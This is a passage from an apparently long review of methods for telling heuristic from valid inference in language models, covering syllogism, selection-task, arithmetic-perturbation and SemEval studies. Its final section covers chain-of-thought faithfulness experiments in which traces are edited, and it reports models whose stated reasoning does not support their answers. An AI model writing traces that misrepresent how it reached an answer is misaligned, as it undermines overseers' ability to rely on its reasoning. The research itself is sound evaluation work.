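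The fine-tuned LLaMA had seen every premise pair in training, so it could have achieved its high score on two-premise problems with a lookup table of 64 rows. Longer problems are a better test, and Bertolazzi and colleagues made them by replacing a premise such as "all A are B" with a chain of two or three "all" premises. Accuracy fell from 99.05% with two premises to 94.17% with three and 85.36% with four. A table of premise pairs has no entries for the longer problems, so the model must have learned something more general. Bertolazzi and colleagues could not rule out a more sophisticated kind of pattern matching, and they took the fall in accuracy as support for this. However, a reasoner who applied valid rules and occasionally slipped would also do worse on longer problems.

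### Conversion errors

After fine-tuning, illicit conversion predicted 58% of LLaMA's errors on valid pairs, more than atmosphere did. But the published predictions for conversion include "nothing follows" for 12 of the 27 valid pairs, so a model that gave this answer too readily would also appear to fit, even if it never reversed a premise.

*Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (Ando and Mineshima, 2026) tested two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, for conversion errors. The models had to say whether the conclusion of each of 285 syllogisms followed from the premises, contradicted them or did neither. In some problems the right answer was "neither", but a reader who wrongly reversed a premise would think the conclusion followed. For example, "all B are A" and "no B are C" do not imply "no C are A", but they would if the first premise were "all A are B".

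When the problems were written in plain English, GPT-4o-mini answered 52.6% of these conversion problems correctly and 69.9% of the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.2% and 84.6%. Ando and Mineshima concluded that GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to conversion errors. But both models did badly whenever the right answer was "neither", so the fair comparison is between the conversion problems and other problems with that answer.

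The percentages imply that 19 of the 95 "neither" problems were conversion problems. GPT-4o-mini got 10 of those 19 right (53%) and 14 of the other 76 (18%). Claude got 16 of the 19 right (84%) and 44 of the other 76 (58%). Both models did better on the problems that invite conversion. The sample is small and the two groups may differ in other ways, but these results are not evidence that conversion caused the errors. They fit the more general pattern in PaLM 2 and LLaMA, which had trouble recognising that a conclusion does not follow.

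### Matching bias in the selection task

Abe and colleagues tested nine open models on 160 versions of Wason's card task. Half of the versions used rules about duties and half used arbitrary rules. Each half had 20 rules for each of the four ways to include or omit "not" in the "if" and "then" parts. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right cards.

Every model did better on rules about duties than on arbitrary rules, as people do. Three of the four reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before answering, were nearly perfect on the duty rules. With no examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored 100% on duty rules and 70% on arbitrary ones, Qwen3 32B scored 98.8% and 60%, and Qwen3 14B scored 97.5% and 52.5%. Their scores on arbitrary rules are far above the figure of under 10% for people, but the models' success still depended on what the rules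 were about.

Abe and colleagues tested for matching bias by comparing how often a model chose cards named in the rule with how often it chose unnamed cards that had the same logical role. The table shows the results for two models.

| What the card does | Turn it? | gpt-oss-20b, duties: named / not named | gpt-oss-120b, arbitrary: named / not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the "if" part true | Yes | 100% / 85% | 100% / 100% |
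| Makes the "if" part false | No | 15% / 0% | 2.5% / 20% |
| Makes the "then" part true | No | 52.5% / 7.5% | 5% / 25% |
| Makes the "then" part false | Yes | 92.5% / 47.5% | 95% / 95% |

gpt-oss-20b was more likely to choose a card in any of the four roles when the rule named it, as matching bias predicts. It chose the card that makes the "then" part true on only 30% of the problems, whereas someone seeking confirmation would always choose it. The model chose the card that makes the "then" part false far more often when the rule named it, so matching sometimes led to the right answer.

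The larger reasoning models made too few errors on duties to show much of a pattern. On arbitrary rules, all four reasoning models did the opposite of matching, choosing the two unnecessary cards more often when the rule did not name them. The last column of the table shows this for gpt-oss-120b.

The wording of the task may explain this. One rule was that if a card does not show a musical note, the opposite side does not contain a word describing a feeling. The cards showed a note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast". The expected answer was the percent sign and "Sad", but both gpt-oss models also turned over "Fast". Read literally, the rule applies to "Fast" too, because it is not a musical note, and a feeling word on the back would break the rule. The expected answer assumes that each card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other, but the sample prompt that Abe and colleagues published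 does not include this assumption.

On the literal reading, rules with two negations also require the card that makes the "then" part true, and the larger gpt-oss model chose it on 45% of these rules. Rules without negations also require the card that makes the "if" part false, which the model chose on 40% of them. If only the "then" part is negative, no extra cards are necessary, and the model chose almost none. The literal reading only partly explains the model's choices, because a negation in the "if" part alone should make all four cards necessary, and the model rarely chose the extra two. Still, some apparent errors on arbitrary rules may be correct on the literal reading.

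### Newer models leave few errors to compare

Errors become harder to match to a heuristic as models improve. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) asked 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 syllogisms followed, under 12 combinations of prompt and sampling settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 scored at least 99%, while Llama 3.2 1B scored 52%. Gemini 2.5 Flash made about eight errors in 1,920 judgements, too few to match with any theory.

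These four models' correct answers are more informative than their errors. The models accepted almost no invalid arguments, even though the test included some that fit the atmosphere rule, such as "All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects". A model that judged conclusions by atmosphere would have accepted that argument.

Weaker models made many errors, but these are easy to misread. Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive score, and Llama 3.2 3B had the highest, at 47 points. However, Poddar and colleagues included nonsense conclusions among the unbelievable ones, so 122 of the 160 conclusions counted as unbelievable. A model that rejected every argument without reading it would be right on 78% of the problems where logic and belief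 agree and 26% of those where they conflict, so it would have a belief bias score of 52 points even though belief had no influence on its answers.

Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of valid arguments. The two models with negative scores, Gemma 3 27B and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-Next, instead accepted too many arguments. For these models at least, the score may mostly reflect a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

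A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, tried to reduce this problem by balancing validity and believability. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), its 960 syllogisms were split evenly among the four combinations, and the ranking rewarded both accuracy and a low content effect. The leaderboard in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) lists several entries with 100% accuracy and no content effect. These scores may not come from language models alone, since the ITLC team, for example, used a deterministic parser, and the FregeLogic system included a formal solver.

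On the leaderboard, two teams with 99.48% accuracy received combined scores of only 57.68 because their content effect was 1.06, while another team with 97.91% accuracy and a content effect of 0.02 received 95.81. At 99.48% accuracy, a system makes about one error in 190 problems, so the believability of a single conclusion can greatly affect the system's rank.

### What changed between model generations

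*A Syllogistic Probe* tests more recent models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but only on the 24 forms valid in traditional logic. GPT-4o, from 2024, accepted about 93% of the English arguments. GPT-5 accepted every argument of the 15 forms valid in modern logic and rejected every argument of the other nine. OpenAI's o3 did almost the same. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed modern logic on one set of English terms and traditional logic on another.

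*A Syllogistic Probe* interprets the overall trend as a shift from traditional to modern logic as models become larger and learn to reason at length. The evidence that smaller models use traditional logic is weak, because a model that accepted every argument would score 100% by the traditional standard. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen model tested, did accept every argument in English. GPT-5 does distinguish between forms, but following the atmosphere heuristic would produce the same distinction. The conclusion has the quantifier and polarity that atmosphere predicts in all 15 forms that modern logic accepts, but not in the other nine, which draw a "some" conclusion from two "all" premises or a "some ... not" conclusion from "all" and "no". A model that accepted only conclusions that fit the atmosphere would therefore also score 100% by the modern standard.

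GPT-5 probably doesn't rely on the atmosphere heuristic, since Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS-20B were good at rejecting invalid arguments that fit it. A test on the premise pairs with no valid conclusion could settle the question, which the 24 forms cannot do. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a 2026 frontier model on all 64 premise pairs.

Anyone who runs such a test must decide which logic to use for scoring. A model that followed modern logic perfectly would answer "nothing follows" on the five pairs that need the existence assumption, so it would score 59 out of 64 (92%) by the psychologists' standard despite making no faulty inferences. Its answers would still be easy to distinguish from those of the atmosphere rule, which gives an "all" or "no" conclusion on each of those five pairs.

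### Problems designed to produce human errors

Researchers can also obtain enough errors by writing problems that people are likely to get wrong. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, using the erotetic theory of reasoning. According to this theory, people treat a set of alternatives as possible answers to a question and discard alternatives too quickly when new information seems to favour one of them.

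Suppose that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. We then learn that Sally has a king. In one study, 60% of people agreed that Mary must have an ace, because the king seems to support the first alternative. But Sally can have a king even if the second alternative is true.

Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy and gave them to 38 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were the fallacies that the theory predicts. The correlation was modest (0.36), and Richardson and colleagues do not claim to have identified a cause. In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus (2023) found a similar trend in earlier models, with human-like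 fallacies rising from 18% of judgements in GPT-3 to 34% in GPT-4.

Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises, which doesn't change what follows from them. Many of the models then committed significantly fewer fallacies, as people do.

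## Changing the problem to separate heuristic from inference

When a model makes very few errors, those errors reveal little about its method. Researchers can instead change one feature of a problem and check whether the model's answer changes or stays the same as valid inference requires. An invariance test changes the problem's surface content but keeps its logical form, so the correct answer stays the same. A sensitivity test changes the logical form so that the correct answer changes, while keeping the surface content as close as possible to the original.

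### Why both kinds of test are necessary

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives two arguments that could serve as an invariance test. The first is that all students read and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The second is that all students read and some readers are professors, so some students are professors. Both have the same invalid form, but people often accept the first and are much less likely to accept the second, so the subject matter is affecting their judgement.

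Someone who used the atmosphere heuristic would pass this test. One premise contains "some" and neither is negative, so the heuristic favours a "some" conclusion whatever the argument is about, and this reasoner would wrongly accept both arguments. A model that called every argument invalid would also pass, and its answers would be correct.

A sensitivity test detects both a model that uses the atmosphere heuristic and one that always answers "invalid". "All hunters are analysts; all analysts are swimmers; therefore all hunters are swimmers" is valid. Changing the second premise to "all swimmers are analysts" makes the argument invalid while keeping the same words. A model using the atmosphere heuristic judges both versions valid, and the model that always answers "invalid" rejects both. Adding "not" to the rule in Wason's selection task similarly separates matching bias from a search for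 confirmation.

Sensitivity tests are not enough either, because a model whose answer changed with every small change of wording would do well on them.

The 14-model study by Poddar and colleagues shows that a model can answer consistently across versions of a problem and still often be wrong. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.2 3B each gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions 92.1% of the time. But DeepSeek was right in 95.8% of its judgements overall, while Llama was right in only 59.2% and was consistent mainly because it rejected almost every syllogism.

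*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a sensitivity test for arithmetic. The test keeps the text of a school word problem but redefines the signs for the four basic operations. The new definitions appear in the prompt and differ from problem to problem. If *a* + *b* now means *a* plus *b* minus 2, then 44 + 58 is 100. A model that recalls the familiar answer will get this wrong, but so will a model that reasons properly and loses track of the new definitions.

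### How much a diagnostic item is worth

Suppose one model follows valid rules with occasional slips and is right 95% of the time. Another follows the atmosphere heuristic and is right 95% of the time on items where atmosphere and logic agree, but only 5% of the time on diagnostic items. We see some answers and want to know which model wrote them.

Both models have a 0.95 chance of getting an agreeing item right, so each right answer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95 = 1, and even ten leave the odds unchanged. A right answer on a diagnostic item multiplies the odds in favour of valid rules by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and two multiply them by 19² = 361. If valid rules started with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, two right answers on diagnostic items would raise the odds to 361 to 9, a probability of about 98%. One right and one wrong answer would leave the probability at 10%.

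The figure of 361 assumes that the items are independent, meaning that a given model is no more likely to get one right because it got another right. Two syllogisms with the same form and different nouns are not independent. A model that used the atmosphere heuristic but had memorised the answer for that form would get both right, so the second item adds little, and an item with a different form would be better.

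The calculation also compares only two hypotheses. "All A are B; all C are B" is diagnostic for atmosphere, but a model that always answers "nothing follows" gets it right. That model and both heuristics fail on the hardest valid pair, "All B are A; no C are B", but a wrong answer there needs checking, because a model that follows modern logic would also get it wrong.

### Content effects in older and newer models

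Lampinen and colleagues first released their study in 2022 and published it in 2024. They tested Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5, all of which are now old. They wrote new problems so that the models could not recall published ones, and gave the same problems to people.

The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then ..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models did well, and believability had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when believability and validity agreed. Like the students Evans and colleagues tested, people and three of the models were more sensitive to validity when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the selection task, people and models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary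 ones. This difference was significant for people and three models, and marginal for the other two.

The content effect therefore depended on difficulty, which complicates comparisons between generations of models. If a model gets nearly every problem right, its accuracy can show almost no content effect, even if believability still influences the model. In the puddles task, Lampinen and colleagues found traces of a content effect in the models' confidence.

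In a paper published in December 2025, Poddar and colleagues asked 14 models only whether each argument's conclusion followed, then scored the answers against both the argument's validity and the conclusion's believability. On average, the answers matched validity 81.7% of the time and believability 56.2% of the time. Poddar and colleagues concluded that the models were good at formal logic but struggled to judge plausibility, which the prompts had not asked them to do. Validity and believability agree on 82 of the 160 problems, so a perfect judge of validity would score 51.25% on believability. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51.7%, which is a sign that it succeeded at the task it was given. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest believability score, 73.7%, because it rejected most arguments, and most of the conclusions were classed as unbelievable.

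The 14 models were on average 10.81 points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. For the four best models, the difference was under two points. The average difference probably overstates the influence of belief, because a general tendency to reject arguments also raises this average.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11 and its score

The balanced groups in SemEval-2026 Task 11 reduce this confusion. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* gives their sizes in the English training data: 240 valid arguments with plausible conclusions, 240 valid and implausible, 234 invalid and plausible, and 246 invalid and implausible. In one invalid, plausible item that SemEval published for entrants, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal.

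The content effect combines four gaps in accuracy. Two are between valid and invalid arguments, measured separately for plausible and implausible ones. The other two are between plausible and implausible arguments, measured separately for valid and invalid ones. The content effect is the average size of the four gaps, in percentage points, and the score is

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

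Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small Qwen model on syllogisms with abstract placeholders instead of real nouns. They report 96.34% accuracy and a content effect of 2.15. This modest content effect cuts the score by more than half, to 96.34/(1 + ln(1 + 2.15)) = 44.86.

The English test set had 191 items, with 47 or 48 in each group. The table compares the score of Li and colleagues with three others from the competition. The error counts were calculated from the published figures.

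| Errors | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| One | 99.48% | 1.06 | 57.68 |
| Four, one in each group | 97.91% | 0.02 | 95.81 |
| Seven | 96.34% | 2.15 | 44.86 |

A single error lowers one group's accuracy by about two points. That group is part of two of the four gaps, so the average gap is about one point, which lowers the score from 100 to 57.68. Four errors spread evenly across the groups lower the score much less because they leave the groups' accuracies almost equal.

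Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated the content effect expected from an unbiased system. With accuracy *a* in every group and *N* items per group, chance alone produces an average effect of about 200√(*a*(1 − *a*)/(π*N*)). For a system that is 98% accurate, this is about 2.3 points. At the accuracy that Li and colleagues report, it is about 3.1 points. They measured 2.15, so their result is no evidence of a remaining content effect. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four submissions to the main English task had a larger content effect than chance would explain.

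The measure also captures more than the influence of content, because half of it reflects the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. In one version of the FregeLogic system, a language model extracted the form of each argument and a formal solver judged it. This version was right on about 98% of invalid arguments but only 52% of valid ones, and its content effect was 26.28. Almost all of that effect came from a tendency to answer "invalid", since accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments differed by an average of only 3.4 points for valid arguments and 0.8 for invalid ones.

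### A perfect score from a lookup table

*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes one of the entries that scored 100. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, first rewrites each sentence in a standard form, so that "There are no bikes that can be called cars" becomes "No bikes are cars", and replaces the nouns with letters. An ordinary program then identifies the argument's form and looks it up in a list of the 24 valid forms. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the arguments directly, it reached 98.43% accuracy with a content effect of 2.13, for a score of 45.74. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another entry that scored 100 by looking up the form in a table.

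Believability cannot influence the table because the table never receives the nouns. Under the working definition, the whole system performs valid inference over the test's range, but the language model does not decide which arguments are valid. A perfect score in this competition therefore shows that Gemini 3 Flash could reliably extract the form of these arguments, whatever they were about, but not whether a language model can reason.

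Small models were better at extracting an argument's logical form than at judging its validity. Kartáč and colleagues gave 500 training problems to a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It was right 84.17% of the time when it judged the arguments directly, and 95.83% when it only translated them into logical formulas for an automatic theorem prover. When it judged the formulas itself, its accuracy was 79.22%. Its main difficulty was evidently with inference. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which used small language models without a solver, reports a best score of 27.80.

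Some of the reported errors are disagreements about what counts as valid. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* gives an example of what it calls plausibility bias, in which Gemini accepted the argument "No bikes are cars; all bikes are vehicles; therefore some vehicles are bikes". The official answer was "invalid", but the conclusion follows from the second premise alone if at least one bike exists, and the competition assumed that every term applies to something. Kartáč and colleagues discuss a similar item about birds, which fails the strict definition of a syllogism because the term that the premises share also appears in the conclusion. Checking such arguments against a table of 24 forms gives the official answer, while a model that reasoned correctly would lose a point and a large part of its score.

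### Altered mathematics problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic*. They started with GSM8K, a public collection of over 8,000 word problems whose questions and answers many models may have seen in training. They turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems.

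Changing only the names had a small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was near or above the top of the range of scores on the variants, as we would expect if models had seen the originals in training. The drop from the originals to the variants was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses to problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. In a harder version, the price falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the answer is $24. A still harder version also gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes the answer $18. These are sensitivity tests, because the correct answer changes. (*LPDS* (2026) mistakenly describes the added sentences as irrelevant.) Accuracy fell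 faster with each added clause.

Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds clauses that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on this set fell by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, did significantly worse. Showing models eight solved variants of the same problem, without the extra clause, did little to help most of them, though some weaker ones improved considerably.

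Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 could not reason logically and instead imitated solution steps from their training data. The results from the two kinds of added clause support this better together than either does alone, because a model that used every number in the text might solve the phone problems but would fail on the kiwis, while a model that ignored every added clause would fail on the phone problems but might solve the one about kiwis.

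### Replies to GSM-Symbolic

Variation between sets of problems is weaker evidence than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the variants into 50 sets of 100 and found that scores on the best and worst sets differed by over 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. They thought a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary like this. But if a reasoner had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 would have a standard deviation of four points, and the expected gap between the best and worst of 50 sets would be about 18 points. Real problems differ in difficulty, which shrinks the expected gap, but occasional slips could still account for much of the variation.

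Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that lets difficulty vary by template. Only eight showed a significant difference between originals and variants. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When the analysis accounted for number size, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight. Five of the eight showed no significant difference under any of four other prompt formats.

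The remaining failures seemed to have different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2B improved when it was prompted to list the given quantities first, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. Llama 3 8B often returned empty answers when the format changed. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than the repetition of learned patterns.

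This reply shows that a drop in accuracy on altered problems does not always mean a failure of reasoning, but it has limits. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the kiwi problems, which produced by far the largest drops. They also left out proprietary models and models released since the original study, and every model they tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

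### Results for newer models

The kiwi errors are from 2024 and are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Strong recent models do well on tests of invariance with syllogisms. In the study by Poddar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to all four versions of a problem 99% of the time and was right 99.6% of the time.

Gemini 3 Flash was still less accurate in the SemEval competition when problems included irrelevant premises. In one part of the task, entrants had to pick out the premises that supported the conclusion and ignore the rest. When Gemini answered directly, its accuracy on validity in English was 95.78% with extra premises and 98.43% without them. Across 12 languages, it was 86.98% with extra premises and 96.87% without them.

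*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The stronger models largely handled changes of format and wording. They failed most clearly on questions with impossible premises, where the right response is to say that there is no answer. PaLM 2 and LLaMA-3 almost never gave a similar response, "nothing follows", to syllogisms. This weakness appears only when a change should alter the answer, so an invariance test would miss it.

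### Other reasons for failing a test

Accuracy may fall on an altered problem just because the problem is harder. In the phone example, the original needs four arithmetic operations and the version with one more price needs seven. A reasoner that used no shortcuts and got each operation right 97% of the time would solve the original 89% of the time and the longer version 81%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the accelerating fall in accuracy as evidence against formal reasoning, but they noted that an added clause may not add exactly one step. Both versions should therefore have the same number of steps, or the analysis should allow for the difference.

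Length is easier to control. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) pairs each irrelevant clause with a filler clause that has the same length and numbers but does not suggest a calculation. If a model solves the problem with the filler but fails with the original clause, the clause's meaning must have caused the failure. In a related check, padding the problems with filler changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, so extra length alone did little harm.

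Changing a problem can also make it ambiguous. School problems rarely include unneeded numbers, so a reader might suspect that the small kiwis are there for a reason. That is a weak reason to answer 185, because the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, but other added clauses may be less clear. Giving the same items to people, as Lampinen and colleagues do, helps catch this, since an item that careful people also read in two ways is a bad test.

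Other failures happen in reading, before inference begins. In the ITLC team's test, the English original of one syllogism distinguished dogs from canines, but the French translation used "chien" for both. One premise became "every dog is a dog", and the program rejected a valid argument. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) describes the same risk in mathematics, where a model may translate a problem into the wrong program and the computer then runs the wrong calculation without error. Misreading also explains FregeLogic's tendency to answer "invalid", because a misread premise usually makes a valid argument invalid but seldom makes an invalid one valid.

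Whether a reading failure counts against a model depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know if a model can draw inferences should give it the premises in a plain standard form and see whether the errors disappear. For someone who plans to rely on the model's judgement of ordinary prose, reading errors are as harmful as logical errors.

### What passing cannot rule out

A model can pass every published alteration and still use a shortcut that none of them targets. For example, it might have learned to ignore remarks about the size or colour of fruit. It would then answer the kiwi problem correctly, but would get it wrong if Oliver gave away the five small ones and the model ignored that clause too. The risk grows once a test is public, because developers can train on it. *GSM-SEM* (2026) addresses this by generating new variants for each round of testing while keeping the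 final answer the same. These are harder to memorise, but a model that remembers the original answer would still be right, so variants with different answers are also needed.

If a model solves 300 fresh random problems without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on problems from the same source is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would solve all 300 only 5% of the time. This holds whatever method the model uses, but only for problems from that source. On long chains of random premises, for example, a model that always answered "nothing follows" could be right almost every time. The sample must therefore contain many problems on which the known shortcuts fail. Even then, the model may use an unknown shortcut that fails only on problems the source rarely produces.

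## Editing the reasoning trace to see whether the answer depends on it

In the tests described so far, researchers change the problem and check only the answer. A model could pass all of these tests even if its traces had no effect on its answers. To test the trace itself, researchers change a step in a trace the model has written, let the model continue from there, and check whether the answer changes to match the edit.

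### A short example

Suppose the premises are that all hunters are analysts, all analysts are swimmers and no swimmers are pilots. A model writes "All hunters are swimmers" as its first step and concludes that no hunters are pilots. We then replace the first step. The table shows the conclusion we should expect for each way the model might use its trace.

| First step | Valid inference from the trace | Atmosphere heuristic applied to the trace | Edit ignored or repaired |
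|---|---|---|---|
| All hunters are swimmers (original) | No hunters are pilots | No hunters are pilots | No hunters are pilots |
| Some hunters are swimmers | Some hunters are not pilots | Some hunters are not pilots | No hunters are pilots |
| No hunters are swimmers | Nothing follows | No hunters are pilots | No hunters are pilots |

Changing "all" to "some" in a step of the trace shows whether the model uses that step. It doesn't show whether the model reasons validly, because applying the atmosphere heuristic to the edited trace would give the same answer as valid inference. Changing "all" to "no" separates valid inference from the atmosphere heuristic, but the heuristic then gives the same answer as ignoring the edit, so both edits are needed to distinguish all three.

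The last column covers both a model that had settled on its answer before writing the trace, so that the trace did not affect it, and a model that worked out the conclusion again from the premises, which are still in the prompt. The equations in *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) show why the two are hard to tell apart. If *q* is the question, each step is a function of *q* and the earlier steps, *s*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*q*, *s*₁, ..., *s*ᵢ₋₁), and the answer is a function of *q* and all the steps. An edit fixes the value of one step, and the model computes the later steps from it. But *q* appears in every equation, so the question can still affect the answer without going through the edited step.

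Running the edit twice can help distinguish a step the model didn't need from an error it repaired. The model continues reasoning after the edit in the first run and must answer immediately in the second. If it gives the original answer only when it can write more, the later text probably repaired the error. If it gives the original answer both times, it probably didn't need the step, although it could have made a simple repair without writing anything.

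### Four edits from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning traces of a 175-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic in four ways. They cut the trace short, reworded it, replaced it with rows of dots, or inserted a mistake into it. The problems came from eight multiple-choice tests, and the traces averaged only four sentences.

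In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the trace, while the question still gave 24%. The model used the edited figure to get 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead.

The model did not always depend on its trace this much. The table gives results for four of the tests, and its last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the possible positions of the edit.

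| Test | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the science questions, the model could usually answer correctly without the trace. The LogiQA result is more surprising, because many answers depended on the traces, but the traces hardly improved accuracy. The figures for inserted mistakes may be slightly low, since another model wrote the mistakes and up to a fifth of them were not plausible.

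The other two edits tested whether something besides the meaning of the trace was helping. Rewording left accuracy almost unchanged, even though the model doing the rewording was not given the question. The original wording therefore probably did not contain a hidden code. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of the trace. Lanham and colleagues noted, however, that the dots may have been unfamiliar to the model.

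On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate experiment with addition problems, larger models depended less on the trace, and every model depended on it more when the problems were harder. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. A safer conclusion is that larger models' answers depend less on the trace. A model that can add two numbers without writing anything down may still describe the addition accurately, and Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to check what the model was doing.

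### When following the edit is the mistake

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, on 12 open reasoning models and 7,186 problems in seven subjects. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument with a subtle flaw that led to a wrong answer. The researchers inserted this argument at the start of each tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted a case only if the model had disagreed with the flawed argument without the insertion.

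To count as faithful, a model had to meet three conditions:

- Its original reasoning and answer agreed.
- Its reasoning and answer after the insertion also agreed, and if it changed position, it identified the flaw that made it do so.
- Its reasoning or its answer differed from the original.

By this definition, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. The third condition makes that figure hard to interpret. A model that found the flaw, explained it and returned to its original answer would be counted as unfaithful because neither its position nor its answer had changed, while one that accepted every flawed argument and followed it to the wrong answer would get a perfect score.

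This matters most on the logic problems, where the model had to judge a statement true or false. The flawed argument always supported the wrong verdict, so a model that had disagreed with it was right unless it had answered "I don't know". Qwen3-32B was faithful in 88.6% of these cases and gpt-oss-120b in 8.6%. Qwen's high score therefore came mostly from abandoning correct verdicts, which is undesirable in a model that checks arguments.

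The low scores still reflect a problem. Most failures came from the second condition. Often a model dropped the flawed argument without explaining what was wrong with it, or gave an answer that its reasoning did not support. Even if the answer was right, readers could not tell from such a trace why the model gave it. The gpt-oss models tended to abandon the flawed argument immediately, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models more often did so near the end.

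Faithfulness was lowest on code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest on legal questions (70%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix an error in mathematics or code before it can finish, whereas a legal argument can often support either conclusion. They also compared two small models before and after reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. Faithfulness fell from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to rewards that don't depend on whether the reasoning and answer are consistent. The training may instead have taught the models to recover from errors, which also lowers the score.

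In a smaller experiment that raises the same issue, Khanzadeh replaced the first step of a GPT-4o agent's trace with its opposite. The answer stayed essentially the same in 96% of science cases, 92% of general knowledge cases and 20% of mathematics cases. In one case, the agent started from a premise that denied human-caused global warming and still reached its original conclusion. Khanzadeh calls this "catastrophic" for faithfulness, but reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step. The percentages are rough because the paper describes 500 questions in one place and 30 audited traces in another.

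Neither experiment included the leading commercial models of late 2026. Han and colleagues found that such models are hard to test because their developers often block changes to the trace. When the researchers pasted a flawed argument into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's opinion.

### Steps that barely affect the answer

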